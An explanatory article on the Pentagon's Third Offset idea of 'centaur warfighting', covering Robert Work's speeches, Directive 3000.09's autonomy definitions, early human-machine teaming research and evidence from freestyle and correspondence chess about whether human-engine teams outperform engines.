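# Centaur warfighting and human-machine teaming in the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy

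## What did the Pentagon mean by centaur warfighting?

Centaur warfighting is the idea that a person and a machine fight best as a single unit, in which the machine supplies speed and calculation and the person makes the final decision. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a human player who consults a computer. The idea is part of the Third Offset, an effort the Pentagon launched in 2014 to regain a military edge over China and Russia. Its chief advocate was Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official. The broader term, human-machine teaming, covers any military task that people and machines share.

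Work set out the idea on 7 November 2015 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, where Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, had announced the Third Offset a year earlier. The moderator asked what the department had to show for it. According to the Department of Defense's official transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work would not name specific investments but described "the big idea" as human-machine collaboration and combat teaming. He illustrated it with a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs with three personal computers won against grandmasters and supercomputers.

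The word "centaur" does not appear in that transcript. It entered the wider debate through *Centaur Army*, a Breaking Defense article published within days of the speech. The article compared the pilot of an F-35 fighter to the human half of a centaur and the aircraft to the horse. Some officers already knew the term. Tom Greco, head of intelligence at the Army's training command, told Breaking Defense that centaur chess had come up at a recent Army conference, during a discussion of how one helicopter pilot could manage several drones.

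### Two earlier offsets and the case for a third

An offset strategy uses a technological and organisational advantage to counter an opponent's numbers or proximity. In the 1950s the Soviet bloc heavily outnumbered NATO in Europe. According to Work's remarks in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), President Eisenhower asked how many divisions it would take to deter a conventional attack, was told 92, and chose to rely on battlefield nuclear weapons instead. The nuclear threat lost its credibility in the 1970s, once the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal and a limited exchange could grow into a general war. The second offset, which came from a Pentagon research programme begun in 1973, relied on conventional weapons that almost never missed and the sensors and command posts to direct them. It served the United States for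 decades. In Work's judgment, Russia and China were approaching parity in guided weapons by 2015, and the Pentagon needed a third offset.

This history comes from Work, who was arguing for a third offset. He acknowledged at Brookings that some people doubt the first offset worked. His evidence that it did is that Soviet planners redesigned their attack to push forces so deep into NATO's rear that NATO would hesitate to use nuclear weapons there. The redesign shows that Moscow took the weapons seriously, but not that they prevented a war. The case for a third offset rested on more recent events. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015), a speech of 14 December to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Russia's long-range missile strikes in Syria and reports from Ukrainian commanders, who had told the Americans that concentrated artillery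 fire fell on them within minutes of their switching on a radio.

A battle network carried out those artillery strikes. The term refers to the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that a force uses to find, decide on and strike targets. *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels in April 2016, explains it using Britain's air defence in the Second World War. Radar stations and lookouts formed a sensor grid. Underground command posts, linked by telephone, received their reports and decided where to mass the fighters. Spitfires, Hurricanes, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons made up what Work called the effects grid, the part that acts on the enemy. The Third Offset would put artificial intelligence and autonomy into all three parts of the network. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged Work to do this. Its members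 believed that AI had reached an inflection point, though they admitted they could not prove it.

Work wanted to keep people at the centre of such a network for competitive as well as moral reasons. Commercial firms were driving the advances in AI, so any rival could buy them, and he expected no technological lead to last. He thought American personnel would be harder to copy. At CNAS, he predicted that authoritarian governments would distrust their own soldiers and drift toward full automation, as Soviet planners had when they designed their own battle network. He called this a hypothesis, and one Soviet precedent is weak evidence for it. Paul Scharre, a CNAS analyst who had discussed these ideas with Work before Work joined the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the United States' main disadvantage was its institutions.

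### The five categories

Work divided the programme into five building blocks and gave them in the same order each time.

1. Learning machines are systems that learn from data and can respond faster than a person. A jamming aircraft that met an unfamiliar signal used to return to base, where specialists studied the signal and perhaps found a response much later. A learning machine would work out the response during the mission.
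2. Human-machine collaboration means machines helping people make better decisions faster. The F-35 gathers data from every direction, analyses it and displays the result inside the pilot's helmet.
3. Assisted human operations rely on equipment that a person wears, carries or connects to, such as wearable electronics loaded with combat apps for infantry. Work distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, which would alter the body.
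4. Human-machine combat teaming has crewed and uncrewed platforms fighting together, as the Army's Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.
5. Network-enabled autonomous weapons are munitions hardened against jamming and cyberattack. The department was modifying an existing weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb, to work without GPS.

The boundaries between these categories were loose. While discussing assisted human operations at the Reagan Forum, Work predicted that within ten years a robot would be first through a breach, which sounds much more like combat teaming. Nextgov's report on the CNAS speech, *Pentagon wants to go all-in on automation* (2015), described assisted operations as automation that reduces the need for manpower. Work had encouraged that interpretation by mentioning a research project to cut the number of crew in a cockpit.

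At CNAS, Work also described how the pieces would work together. In his example, a force launches seven missiles at a group of enemy warships. One flies high, observes how the ships defend themselves, and detects something that is not in its library. It reports this over the network to a learning machine, which suggests a change to the mission commander. The commander adjusts the plan and has the software of the next seven missiles changed before launch. The human decision comes between salvos, and Work did not describe anyone choosing among the ships while the missiles were in the air. He acknowledged that many in his own department doubted they could perfect or protect such a network.

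He was inconsistent about what he called the weapons category. At the Reagan Forum in November 2015 he called it "autonomous weapons". Five weeks later at CNAS he introduced it as "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons", the wording Nextgov recorded, but said "autonomous weapons" when he recapped the list a few minutes later. At Brookings in December 2016 he called it "better autonomous weapons". These were spoken remarks, and the change at CNAS may only have been shorthand. But the Pentagon had by then defined both terms, and the difference between them is whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

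### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. Suppose that 60 missiles are closing on a warship at two or three times the speed of sound, a scenario Work used. With a person in the loop, the ship's combat system detects and ranks the missiles, but an officer must approve each engagement before it launches an interceptor. With a person on the loop, the system chooses targets and fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, the officer switches the system on and has no further part in what it does.

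The Pentagon defines classes of autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09, the current version of which is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. On the warship, the officer chooses which missiles to destroy, and the system may still track them, time the launch and guide the interceptor. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", so the ship's system would itself decide which missiles to shoot at. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets the officer stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An earlier version of the directive was in force when Work gave his 2015 speeches, but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that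 the revision changed the definition of an autonomous weapon only by dropping the word "human" before "operator".

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, roughly matches a person in the loop to the semi-autonomous class and a person on the loop to the operator-supervised one. The match is imperfect because of the phrase "specific target group", for which the Pentagon's examples include a particular flight of enemy aircraft. If a particular salvo of missiles also counts, the officer on the warship could select all 60 at once, and the system would remain semi-autonomous even though nobody had approved each engagement individually. The article argues that the Pentagon has never made clear how tightly bounded a group must be. It also reports that a White House memorandum has ordered the department to review and update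 the directive within 90 days.

One weapon can also move between classes. Work said at Brookings that the Navy's Aegis combat system has had an automatic option since 1986 for attacks too fast and dense for sailors to sort out by hand. An officer can approve each shot when the option is off, but turning it on makes Aegis an autonomous weapon, which counts as operator-supervised as long as the crew can still halt it.

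Work made exceptions to the centaur model where a human response would come too late. In Brussels he declared that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period", but then described missile defence, in which a person decides to turn the system on and the machine does the rest. At Brookings he listed the exceptions as cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence. Taken together, his statements meant that people would make every offensive decision to use lethal force, but machines could take over in defence when speed required it. Department of Defense rules from 2012 already permitted something close to this. They allowed supervised autonomous weapons to protect crewed ships and bases from saturation attacks, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets.

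The exceptions covered much of the first building block on the list, learning machines. Work wanted these machines to sift intelligence and alert human analysts, which fits the centaur model well enough. He also wanted to use them against cyberattacks, jamming and incoming missiles, where he expected no person to keep up.

Offensive weapons were harder to classify than Work suggested. To reassure the Brookings audience, he recalled a Second World War air group commander who sent his pilots to find the Japanese fleet with orders to attack a carrier if they saw one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on. He said commanders would instruct autonomous machines the same way, so a human would remain in control. Under the 2023 definitions, whether such a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on how the commander limits the search. A weapon sent against a particular flotilla could count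 as semi-autonomous, but one sent to look for any carrier could not, because the weapon would select the ship itself, using the human's priorities, and a type of target is not a specific target group.

### In what sense it was a doctrine

Centaur warfighting lacked the usual marks of a military doctrine, which tells units how to fight, though commentators have called it one. At CNAS, Work gave the example of AirLand Battle, a concept from the second offset period that he said changed the focus of the entire Army. In 2015 the Third Offset had no counterpart. Work told the Reagan Forum that the real trigger would come when the Army began asking what a new AirLand Battle should look like, and he knew that such efforts can fail. Between 1956 and 1961 the Army reorganised its divisions to survive on a nuclear battlefield, found that the technology of the day could not support the scheme, and went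 back to its old structure.

The Third Offset was a theory of deterrence with an investment plan. It aimed to persuade Russia and China that a conventional attack would fail. Work said the department would reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and conceal others for use in war. His public speeches therefore served deterrence directly, which is a reason to read his more confident claims with care. He also acknowledged that the plan was provisional. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said the Third Offset "basically hypothesizes" that AI and autonomy will bring a new era of collaboration and teaming. He had earlier told an audience at CNAS to expect roughly $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five building blocks were sound.

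Any large purchases were to come later. Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation* dates the strategy's official launch to the budget request of 2016, two years after Hagel announced it. In December 2016, shortly before a new administration took over, Work said the department had seeded many demonstrations but had not budgeted long-term money to sustain them. He presented this as a deliberate way to leave his successors free to choose.

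Work's promise in speeches that a human would make every offensive decision to kill described the policy of the officials then in charge and did not bind their successors. The binding text was Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot.

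## Where did the idea of pairing people with machines in war come from?

Psychologists and engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before anyone in the Pentagon compared it to chess. In an influential early attempt, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a group of ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts asked which functions a future air traffic control system should give to people and which to machines. They described four possibilities: a fully automatic system, an automatic system monitored by a person, a semi-automatic system in which people performed a few critical functions, and a system in which people stayed in charge but had better equipment to analyse, send and display data.

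The group's comparison of people and machines became known as Fitts's list. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising familiar things under changing conditions, improvising, making judgments from long experience, and reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. Machines were better at responding quickly or with great force, doing routine work, computing, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing several things at once. Measurements supported some entries. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in flight took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion and that it could not foresee what machines engineers might build.

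Fitts and his colleagues also doubted that people could supervise automatic systems well, because someone with little to do becomes bored and inattentive, and may fall asleep. To take over in an emergency, that person must also understand what was happening just before it. The group recommended that machines monitor people instead, and prevent errors such as assigning two aircraft to the same airspace. It still saw a use for people when things went wrong, because they adapt to sudden failures and may cope better with overload. For example, some automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, when informed observers thought human operators would have connected at least some of the calls.

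### Licklider's partnership

Fitts's group assigned each function to either people or machines. J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people and computers to work on the same problem so closely that it would often be hard to separate their contributions. In 1957 he had recorded how he used his working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. Licklider knew that one person was an inadequate sample, but the record suggested that a computer could take over most of the work around a decision and leave the decision to the person.

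In Licklider's scheme, people would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle rare situations that nobody had programmed for. Computers would test the hypotheses, run simulations and do the clerical work. To show why the two needed to interact quickly, he imagined a commander planning a battle with the computers of 1960. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. A week later the computer runs for a few minutes and prints 20 feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic to explore further, and by then the battle is over. Licklider wrote that a commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

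Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems in which people did whatever engineers had failed to automate. He called those systems "semi-automatic" and thought their operators helped the machine more than it helped them. The distinction matters for centaur warfighting because a person who approves a machine's choices could be either its partner or that kind of operator.

Licklider wrote that symbiosis between people and computers was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

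### Cold War automation

Adam Elkus, a researcher in computational social science, connects Licklider to the Third Offset in *Man, the Machine, and War*, a War on the Rocks article he wrote soon after Work announced the centaur approach. Elkus thinks Licklider's battle example sounds very much like Work, and notes that few people know about the military origins of symbiosis. This strong resemblance does not show that Work took the idea from Licklider. Work also presented teaming as the start of a new era, while Licklider treated it as a temporary stage.

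Several attempts to automate more of the decision came between the two. Elkus recounts that people first worried about the balance between human and machine decisions in nuclear command. Some critics later believed that the second offset's new surveillance and strike systems made combat too fast and complex for people to control. Others feared that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would cause an accidental catastrophe by building artificial intelligence to automate missile defence and conventional command. Elkus does not name particular systems, so his account shows that people had these fears but not how close any project came to removing human control.

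He concluded that full automation was "out of the question", citing research on what engineers call the irony of automation, in which replacing people to make work easier often creates new problems. Teaming might avoid this, but he expected it to be difficult. Soldiers and machines would have to learn how each other worked, and he feared that the human side of the team would get lost.

### How the idea reached Work

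Work was chief executive of CNAS before he joined the Pentagon in 2014. That January, *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014) argued that uncrewed and autonomous systems would become central to warfare. The spread of guided weapons was eroding an American monopoly. Work and Brimley expected deadlier battlefields and the rising cost of personnel and crewed vehicles to shrink the American force, perhaps until it was too small to defeat a sophisticated opponent. The United States would then need larger numbers again, which uncrewed systems could provide more cheaply. Commercial firms were already improving the necessary computers and robots. Work and Brimley also warned that these systems could make it harder to keep a crisis stable.

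CNAS later called the study the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset, in a foreword that was also a tribute to Shawn Brimley, who had died in January 2018. Much of Work's later diagnosis is in the study, but it mainly argued for more uncrewed systems, on grounds of cost and numbers. The centaur idea adds the claim that a person and a machine together will make better decisions than either would alone.

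Scharre probably supplied part of that claim. Work and Brimley thanked him for his contributions to the study, and he went on to lead the CNAS programme that grew out of it. In March 2015, eight months before Work told the chess story at the Reagan Forum, *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) advised militaries to "take a cue" from chess teams of humans and computers. Scharre argued that machines could outperform people at narrow tasks but often failed badly outside the limits of their programming, while people could adapt. He was more confident two days after Work's speech, when *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015), a short press note, declared that hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well", without offering evidence from combat.

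Two popular books had already used freestyle chess to discuss jobs. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen used it to argue that people who worked well with computers would prosper. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), a favourite of Work's according to Breaking Defense, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that workers should race with machines instead of against them. Cowen's influence is easiest to trace in Scharre's CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which cites one of Cowen's blog posts on freestyle chess. Work added a military reason for keeping people involved. He told the Reagan Forum that automated systems use algorithms based on old data, but a thinking adversary changes strategy all the time.

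Robert Work also drew on advisers inside the defence establishment, citing the Defense Science Board's study of autonomy and Paul Kaminski, a former head of Pentagon acquisition. Kaminski had told him that an unmanned fighter was a long way off, but that a pilot could already direct four uncrewed wingmen by choosing among six instructions, as if turning knobs. One instruction was to scan a sector and launch a weapon if an aircraft did not return a signal identifying it as friendly.

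Work had heard two versions of teaming, which differed in what the human decides. In centaur chess the human chooses every move, whereas Kaminski's pilot assigns the task and the wingman decides which aircraft meets the conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, a wingman would be an autonomous weapon if it fired on any aircraft in the sector that failed to identify itself.

### Scharre's case for the centaur

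Scharre set out the argument most fully in 2016, after Work had announced the policy, in the February CNAS report and in a law journal article, "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation". In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) disputed the argument's view of whether humans would direct machines or machines would direct humans.

Scharre first argues in the report that designers can make failures in a complex system less likely but cannot eliminate them, so a weapon needs some way to limit the damage. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were in the loop. The operators failed to prevent either incident, but they could halt the system afterwards. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous battery might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft. An enemy would also have a strong incentive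 to hack such a weapon and turn it on its owners.

Scharre then considers how a machine would handle a situation its designers did not expect. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer warning of an American missile attack was false. An autonomous system in his place, Scharre writes, would have done "Whatever it was programmed to do." But people have weaknesses too, and automation has made weapons more precise. Scharre therefore rejects the choice between people and machines and proposes combining them on a model from chess, in which the computer examines possible moves and catches blunders while the human directs the search, manages the strategy and decides.

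To apply this to weapons, Scharre separates three roles that a person may have in an attack:

- The essential operator does something without which the weapon could not hit its target accurately and effectively.
- The moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target justifies the likely harm to civilians.
- The fail-safe can stop or change the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the circumstances change.

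One person can fill all three roles. In April 1999, an American F-15E crew over Serbia launched a bomb at the suspected position of a mobile radar. The weapons officer steered the bomb using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. He had guided the weapon, judged that the target did not justify the damage, and stopped an attack that had gone wrong.

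Scharre expects automation to take over much of the essential operator's work and often do it better than people. He thinks the other two roles will be far harder to automate, so the best design would automate the first and leave the others to people. His model for this design is C-RAM, a gun system that defends American bases against rockets and mortars. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft so that the gun will not fire there. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot.

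The Serbian case offers only limited support for this design, because that bomb needed a human to guide it anyway. C-RAM is a closer test, since Scharre thinks it could in theory complete an engagement alone. But he relies on an operator's account, which is better evidence of how the design works than of how many errors operators caught. Fitts's warning about inattentive monitors also applies to any human fail-safe. C-RAM reduces this problem by having the operator actively approve each shot, but a person who only watches for malfunctions would have no such task.

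The roles Scharre gives humans also depend on a communications link. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself, but he says its crew can still act as moral agents and fail-safes after release, only if they can see the target area just before impact and send an order to abort. Without a link, they must decide before releasing it. In his 2015 article, Scharre argued that militaries would need people forward on the battlefield to command when long-range communications were degraded. That shortens the link but gives up some of the safety of using uncrewed systems.

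Time is the other limit. Scharre concedes in a footnote that when chess players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He compares this to mass missile attacks, against which militaries already use weapons that fire under human supervision. As computers improve, he writes, the human will eventually add no value in chess, however much time the players have. His source for this was Cowen's November 2013 blog post, "What are Humans Still Good for?"

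If combat followed the same course, it would no longer be true that a centaur fights better. Scharre's case for a moral agent would still hold, because it rests on human responsibility rather than on how well the centaur fights. Work accepted the limit on time when he made exceptions to the centaur model for a few particular missions, but Scharre's footnote implies that the list of exceptions would grow as computers improved.

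## What happened in freestyle chess?

Scharre expected chess computers to stop benefiting from human partners, and two decades of results show roughly when that happened. Human-machine partnership in chess began after Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. Kasparov was world champion when he first played it in February 1996. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), he lost the first game, studied the program's weaknesses, then won three of the remaining five games and drew two. IBM doubled the machine's processing power, and Kasparov lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

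Kasparov responded by proposing that people and computers play as partners. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had a PC running chess software, a format they called advanced chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The result fits his explanation, though six games is a small sample.

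No computer played alone at León, so the match could not show whether a person improves on the machine. Accounts of centaur chess often merge three claims:

- A person with a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves, beats a person without one.
- A person with an engine beats the same engine playing alone.
- A person with an engine beats the best engine available.

A human-engine pair may beat every unaided human merely because its engine would have done so alone. To show that the person adds something, the pair must play better than its engine does alone. A pair with ordinary software might do that and still lose to a supercomputer.

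*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation from synergy. If P is performance, H the human and A the machine, augmentation is P(H + A) − P(H), the machine's help to the human. Synergy is P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the pair's gain over the stronger partner. Kasparov thought contests between humans and machines held little interest after 2004 because the machines had become too strong. From then on, the engine was usually the stronger partner, so a pair usually had to outperform the engine alone to show synergy.

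### The 2005 tournament

The first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament opened in May 2005 on Playchess, the online server of the German software company ChessBase. Entrants could use any help, including engines, databases, books and grandmasters. According to ChessBase, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi put up $20,000, including $10,000 for the winner. A qualifier drew 48 participants from twenty countries. The best of them joined titled players and professional computer teams in a main event of 43, where each side had an hour for the game plus 15 seconds a move.

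The favourites were two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer the PAL Group was developing. The 16-processor version played without human involvement and scored 3.5 points out of 8, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The 32-processor version had some human help and scored 4. The Hydra team said new software, installed two days before the event and not fully tested, had hurt the larger machine's play.

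Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one, Dieb Fritz, was an engine playing alone, and it lost to Vladimir Kosyrev, a grandmaster using a weaker machine. In one game Dieb Fritz had fixed two of its pawns on dark squares by move 17, which restricted its bishop, and it lost the endgame. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) says that only a person could have foreseen that outcome so early. The match is good evidence that a strong player could improve an engine's play in 2005, though it is only one match.

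Chess engines of the period had weaknesses that people could learn to exploit. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in 2008 by closing the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard.

The remaining quarter-finalist was ZackS, which had won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point. Its members kept their names secret, and some spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind it. The members were Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator, and Steven Cramton, a 28-year-old school soccer coach, both from New Hampshire. ZackS beat an international master in the quarter-final and Kosyrev in the semi-final. In the final it beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and an even stronger colleague by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) noted that the field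 included grandmasters rated 1,000 points above Stephen and Cramton. The standard rating formula predicts that a player that much lower rated would score about 0.3 percent of the points in ordinary chess.

Stephen and Cramton (2005) described their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. They used three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they studied it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew how each engine tended to judge different kinds of position, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess.

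Their only win in the final shows how they worked. They chose an opening Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and he had found their sixteenth move in a correspondence game months earlier. Dobrov was soon spending two or three minutes on each move while they gained time on the clock. At move 23 almost every engine ranked a particular pawn move first. The pair moved their queen instead, to hinder the only plan they thought made sense for Dobrov, and made the pawn move one turn later. In very complicated positions, however, they ran short of time, and they thought they had probably been losing one of their quarter-final games.

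Work's version of the story, as Breaking Defense quoted it, is right about the two amateurs and their three PCs. The $20,000 was the whole prize fund, and the winners received half. Supercomputers and grandmasters did enter, but both supercomputers came from one project and neither reached the knockout stage. More importantly, Work's version omits that the grandmasters had computers too. The amateurs, playing as ZackS, won the title by beating other centaurs, so their victory is better evidence about how to run a human-machine team than about whether such teams beat machines.

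Kasparov emphasised how the amateurs had worked. "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone," he wrote, and, more remarkably, superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. A game from the 2004 world championship match shows what he meant by process. Vladimir Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine at first judged to be winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine calculate for longer, found that his own attack would succeed, and won.

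The tournament did not isolate the effect of process, because the teams also differed in hardware, software and opening preparation, and the amateurs' three PCs did not also compete without them. Stephen and Cramton were also good at handling engines. Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) call the conclusion "Kasparov's Law" in a military article, *Weak Human, Strong Force*, but accept that a "weak human" still has to understand the machine. ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth PAL/CSS event under another name, which suggests that his skill with engines was real.

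### The machines catch up

The PAL Group sponsored seven more tournaments, the last in 2008, and specialists in computer chess came to dominate them. An entry from the Hydra project won the second, and a team led by Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of Rybka, won the third. By the sixth, in 2007, an unaided machine could outscore most of the field but not the best teams. That tournament had 112 participants, and Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing on its own, finished first in the main stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the ten-player final, which Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

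Tournament standings cannot separate a team's human skill from its hardware. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, compared move quality instead in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a 2013 engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly under half of the top places for lowest average error per move. The best engine results on average error came from matches with slower time limits, which may have favoured the engines. Neither measure compares a team with its own engine.

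By November 2013 Cowen, whose blog post Scharre later cited, doubted that centaurs still had much advantage. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament on the Infinity Chess server, and the best human-machine team came third. Kasparov said that year that he was still confident a machine with the right operator could beat the strongest computers, but tournament results no longer clearly supported that view.

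Engines then improved where people had helped most. In December 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Earlier engines had scored positions using rules that people designed. *Diversifying AI* reports that almost all modern engines now score positions with a neural network, as AlphaZero did.

### Correspondence chess

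People continued to improve on the engines' play for longer in correspondence chess than in freestyle chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its games last for months or years, so players have far more time to question a computer's choice than they had in the PAL/CSS events.

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes a game in which the engines of the day favoured a move that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. He won with a different move, whose value lay beyond the depth the engines could search. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that he had prepared before the game and checked by computer. Edwards (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that neural engines had changed everything within about two years. He won the world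 title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In 1996, by contrast, he had won a North American tournament with a margin of nine.

Edwards thought the main remaining hope of winning was to manoeuvre slowly behind a fixed pawn structure, towards a goal too distant for an engine to find. He tried this in the world final, with a plan that required his opponent to advance one pawn by three squares. It took him 37 moves to induce the first step, and he believed he could force the second. But that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed plans, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

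The next world final ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and produced 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games were wins only because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. Ten players shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). In the following final, 54 percent of the games had finished by the time of Tani's 2026 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and all of those were draws. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put the draw rate at around 98 percent in many correspondence tournaments. He was organising a trial of a scoring system that would give more points to the player with the better side of a draw.

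These draws show that even the best correspondence players can no longer gain an edge over one another. They are weaker evidence of how a person with an engine would do against the same engine alone, because no unaided engines play in the ICCF finals. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as these results suggest, a human partner can't improve the score of an engine that never makes a losing mistake.

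People therefore went on adding measurable strength for longer when they had more time to think. In games of an hour or two, their advantage was narrowing by 2007, and by 2017 an unaided engine could win a tournament ahead of the best teams. In correspondence chess, their advantage lasted until neural engines became widespread, sometime between 2017 and the final that began in 2022. Firmer evidence would require a match in which both sides had the same engine, hardware and time limit but only one included a person, and none of these competitions held one.

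Someone using a current engine would still beat any unaided human, but no tournament result from 2025 or 2026 shows that the person makes the engine stronger. The best recent case for a human contribution comes from a simulation. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) combined Leela, a neural engine that learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves. The combination had high potential to outperform either partner, so human-like moves could in principle still help a much stronger engine. This depended on recognizing when each partner had the advantage, and in this experiment a network trained to do so did better than a chess expert.

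Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a person who overrides a much stronger engine is more likely to spoil a move than to improve it. They still see value in choosing and configuring the engines, and cite tournament evidence that this skill came to matter more as ordinary chess ability mattered less. A person in that role can leave every move to the machine, whereas in the centaur that Work described, the human makes the final decision.

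## Does the chess result carry over to combat?

Work used freestyle chess to argue that people and machines would perform better together than apart. Breaking Defense noted in its 2015 article that the centaur model also appealed because the military was uneasy about letting robots decide to use lethal force. Chess has no bearing on that unease, because a chess move harms nobody and no player has to answer for a death. A military might keep a person in charge for moral or legal reasons even if the person made the system less accurate. The chess evidence concerns only performance, and it applies to war only if combat shares the features that made a human partner useful in chess.

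### How combat differs from chess

A commander sees only part of the battlefield, through sensors that an enemy can jam or fool, whereas chess players see the whole board and cannot disguise their pieces. Missing information favours the human-machine pair if the person has information that the machine lacks. The F-15E officer over Serbia spared what looked like a church because he recognised a steeple, but an operator who sees only the machine's summary has no such advantage. Deception also favours the pair, though less clearly. An enemy who learns which features a targeting program uses to identify targets can build decoys that it misidentifies every time, much as Nakamura beat Rybka by steering it into positions it misjudged. A person may notice that the scene makes no sense, though armies have also used decoys to fool people for centuries.

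Because chess has fixed rules, a program can work out the exact result of any move and generate as many training games as it needs. AlphaZero learned that way, without human games. Nobody can list every move available in a war, and a machine trained on simulated wars learns only what their designers already believe about fighting. Both differences favour the human-machine team in open-ended problems such as planning a campaign. They matter less in missile defence, where most of the rules are physical laws and engineers can simulate many attacks. The historian Lawrence Freedman makes a similar distinction in his foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), a book from the Air Force's university press. He calls missile defence the sort of problem AI is excellent at solving, because it is relatively narrow and plenty of information is available. Many other military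 problems involve setting priorities for scarce resources while relying on networks that do not always work.

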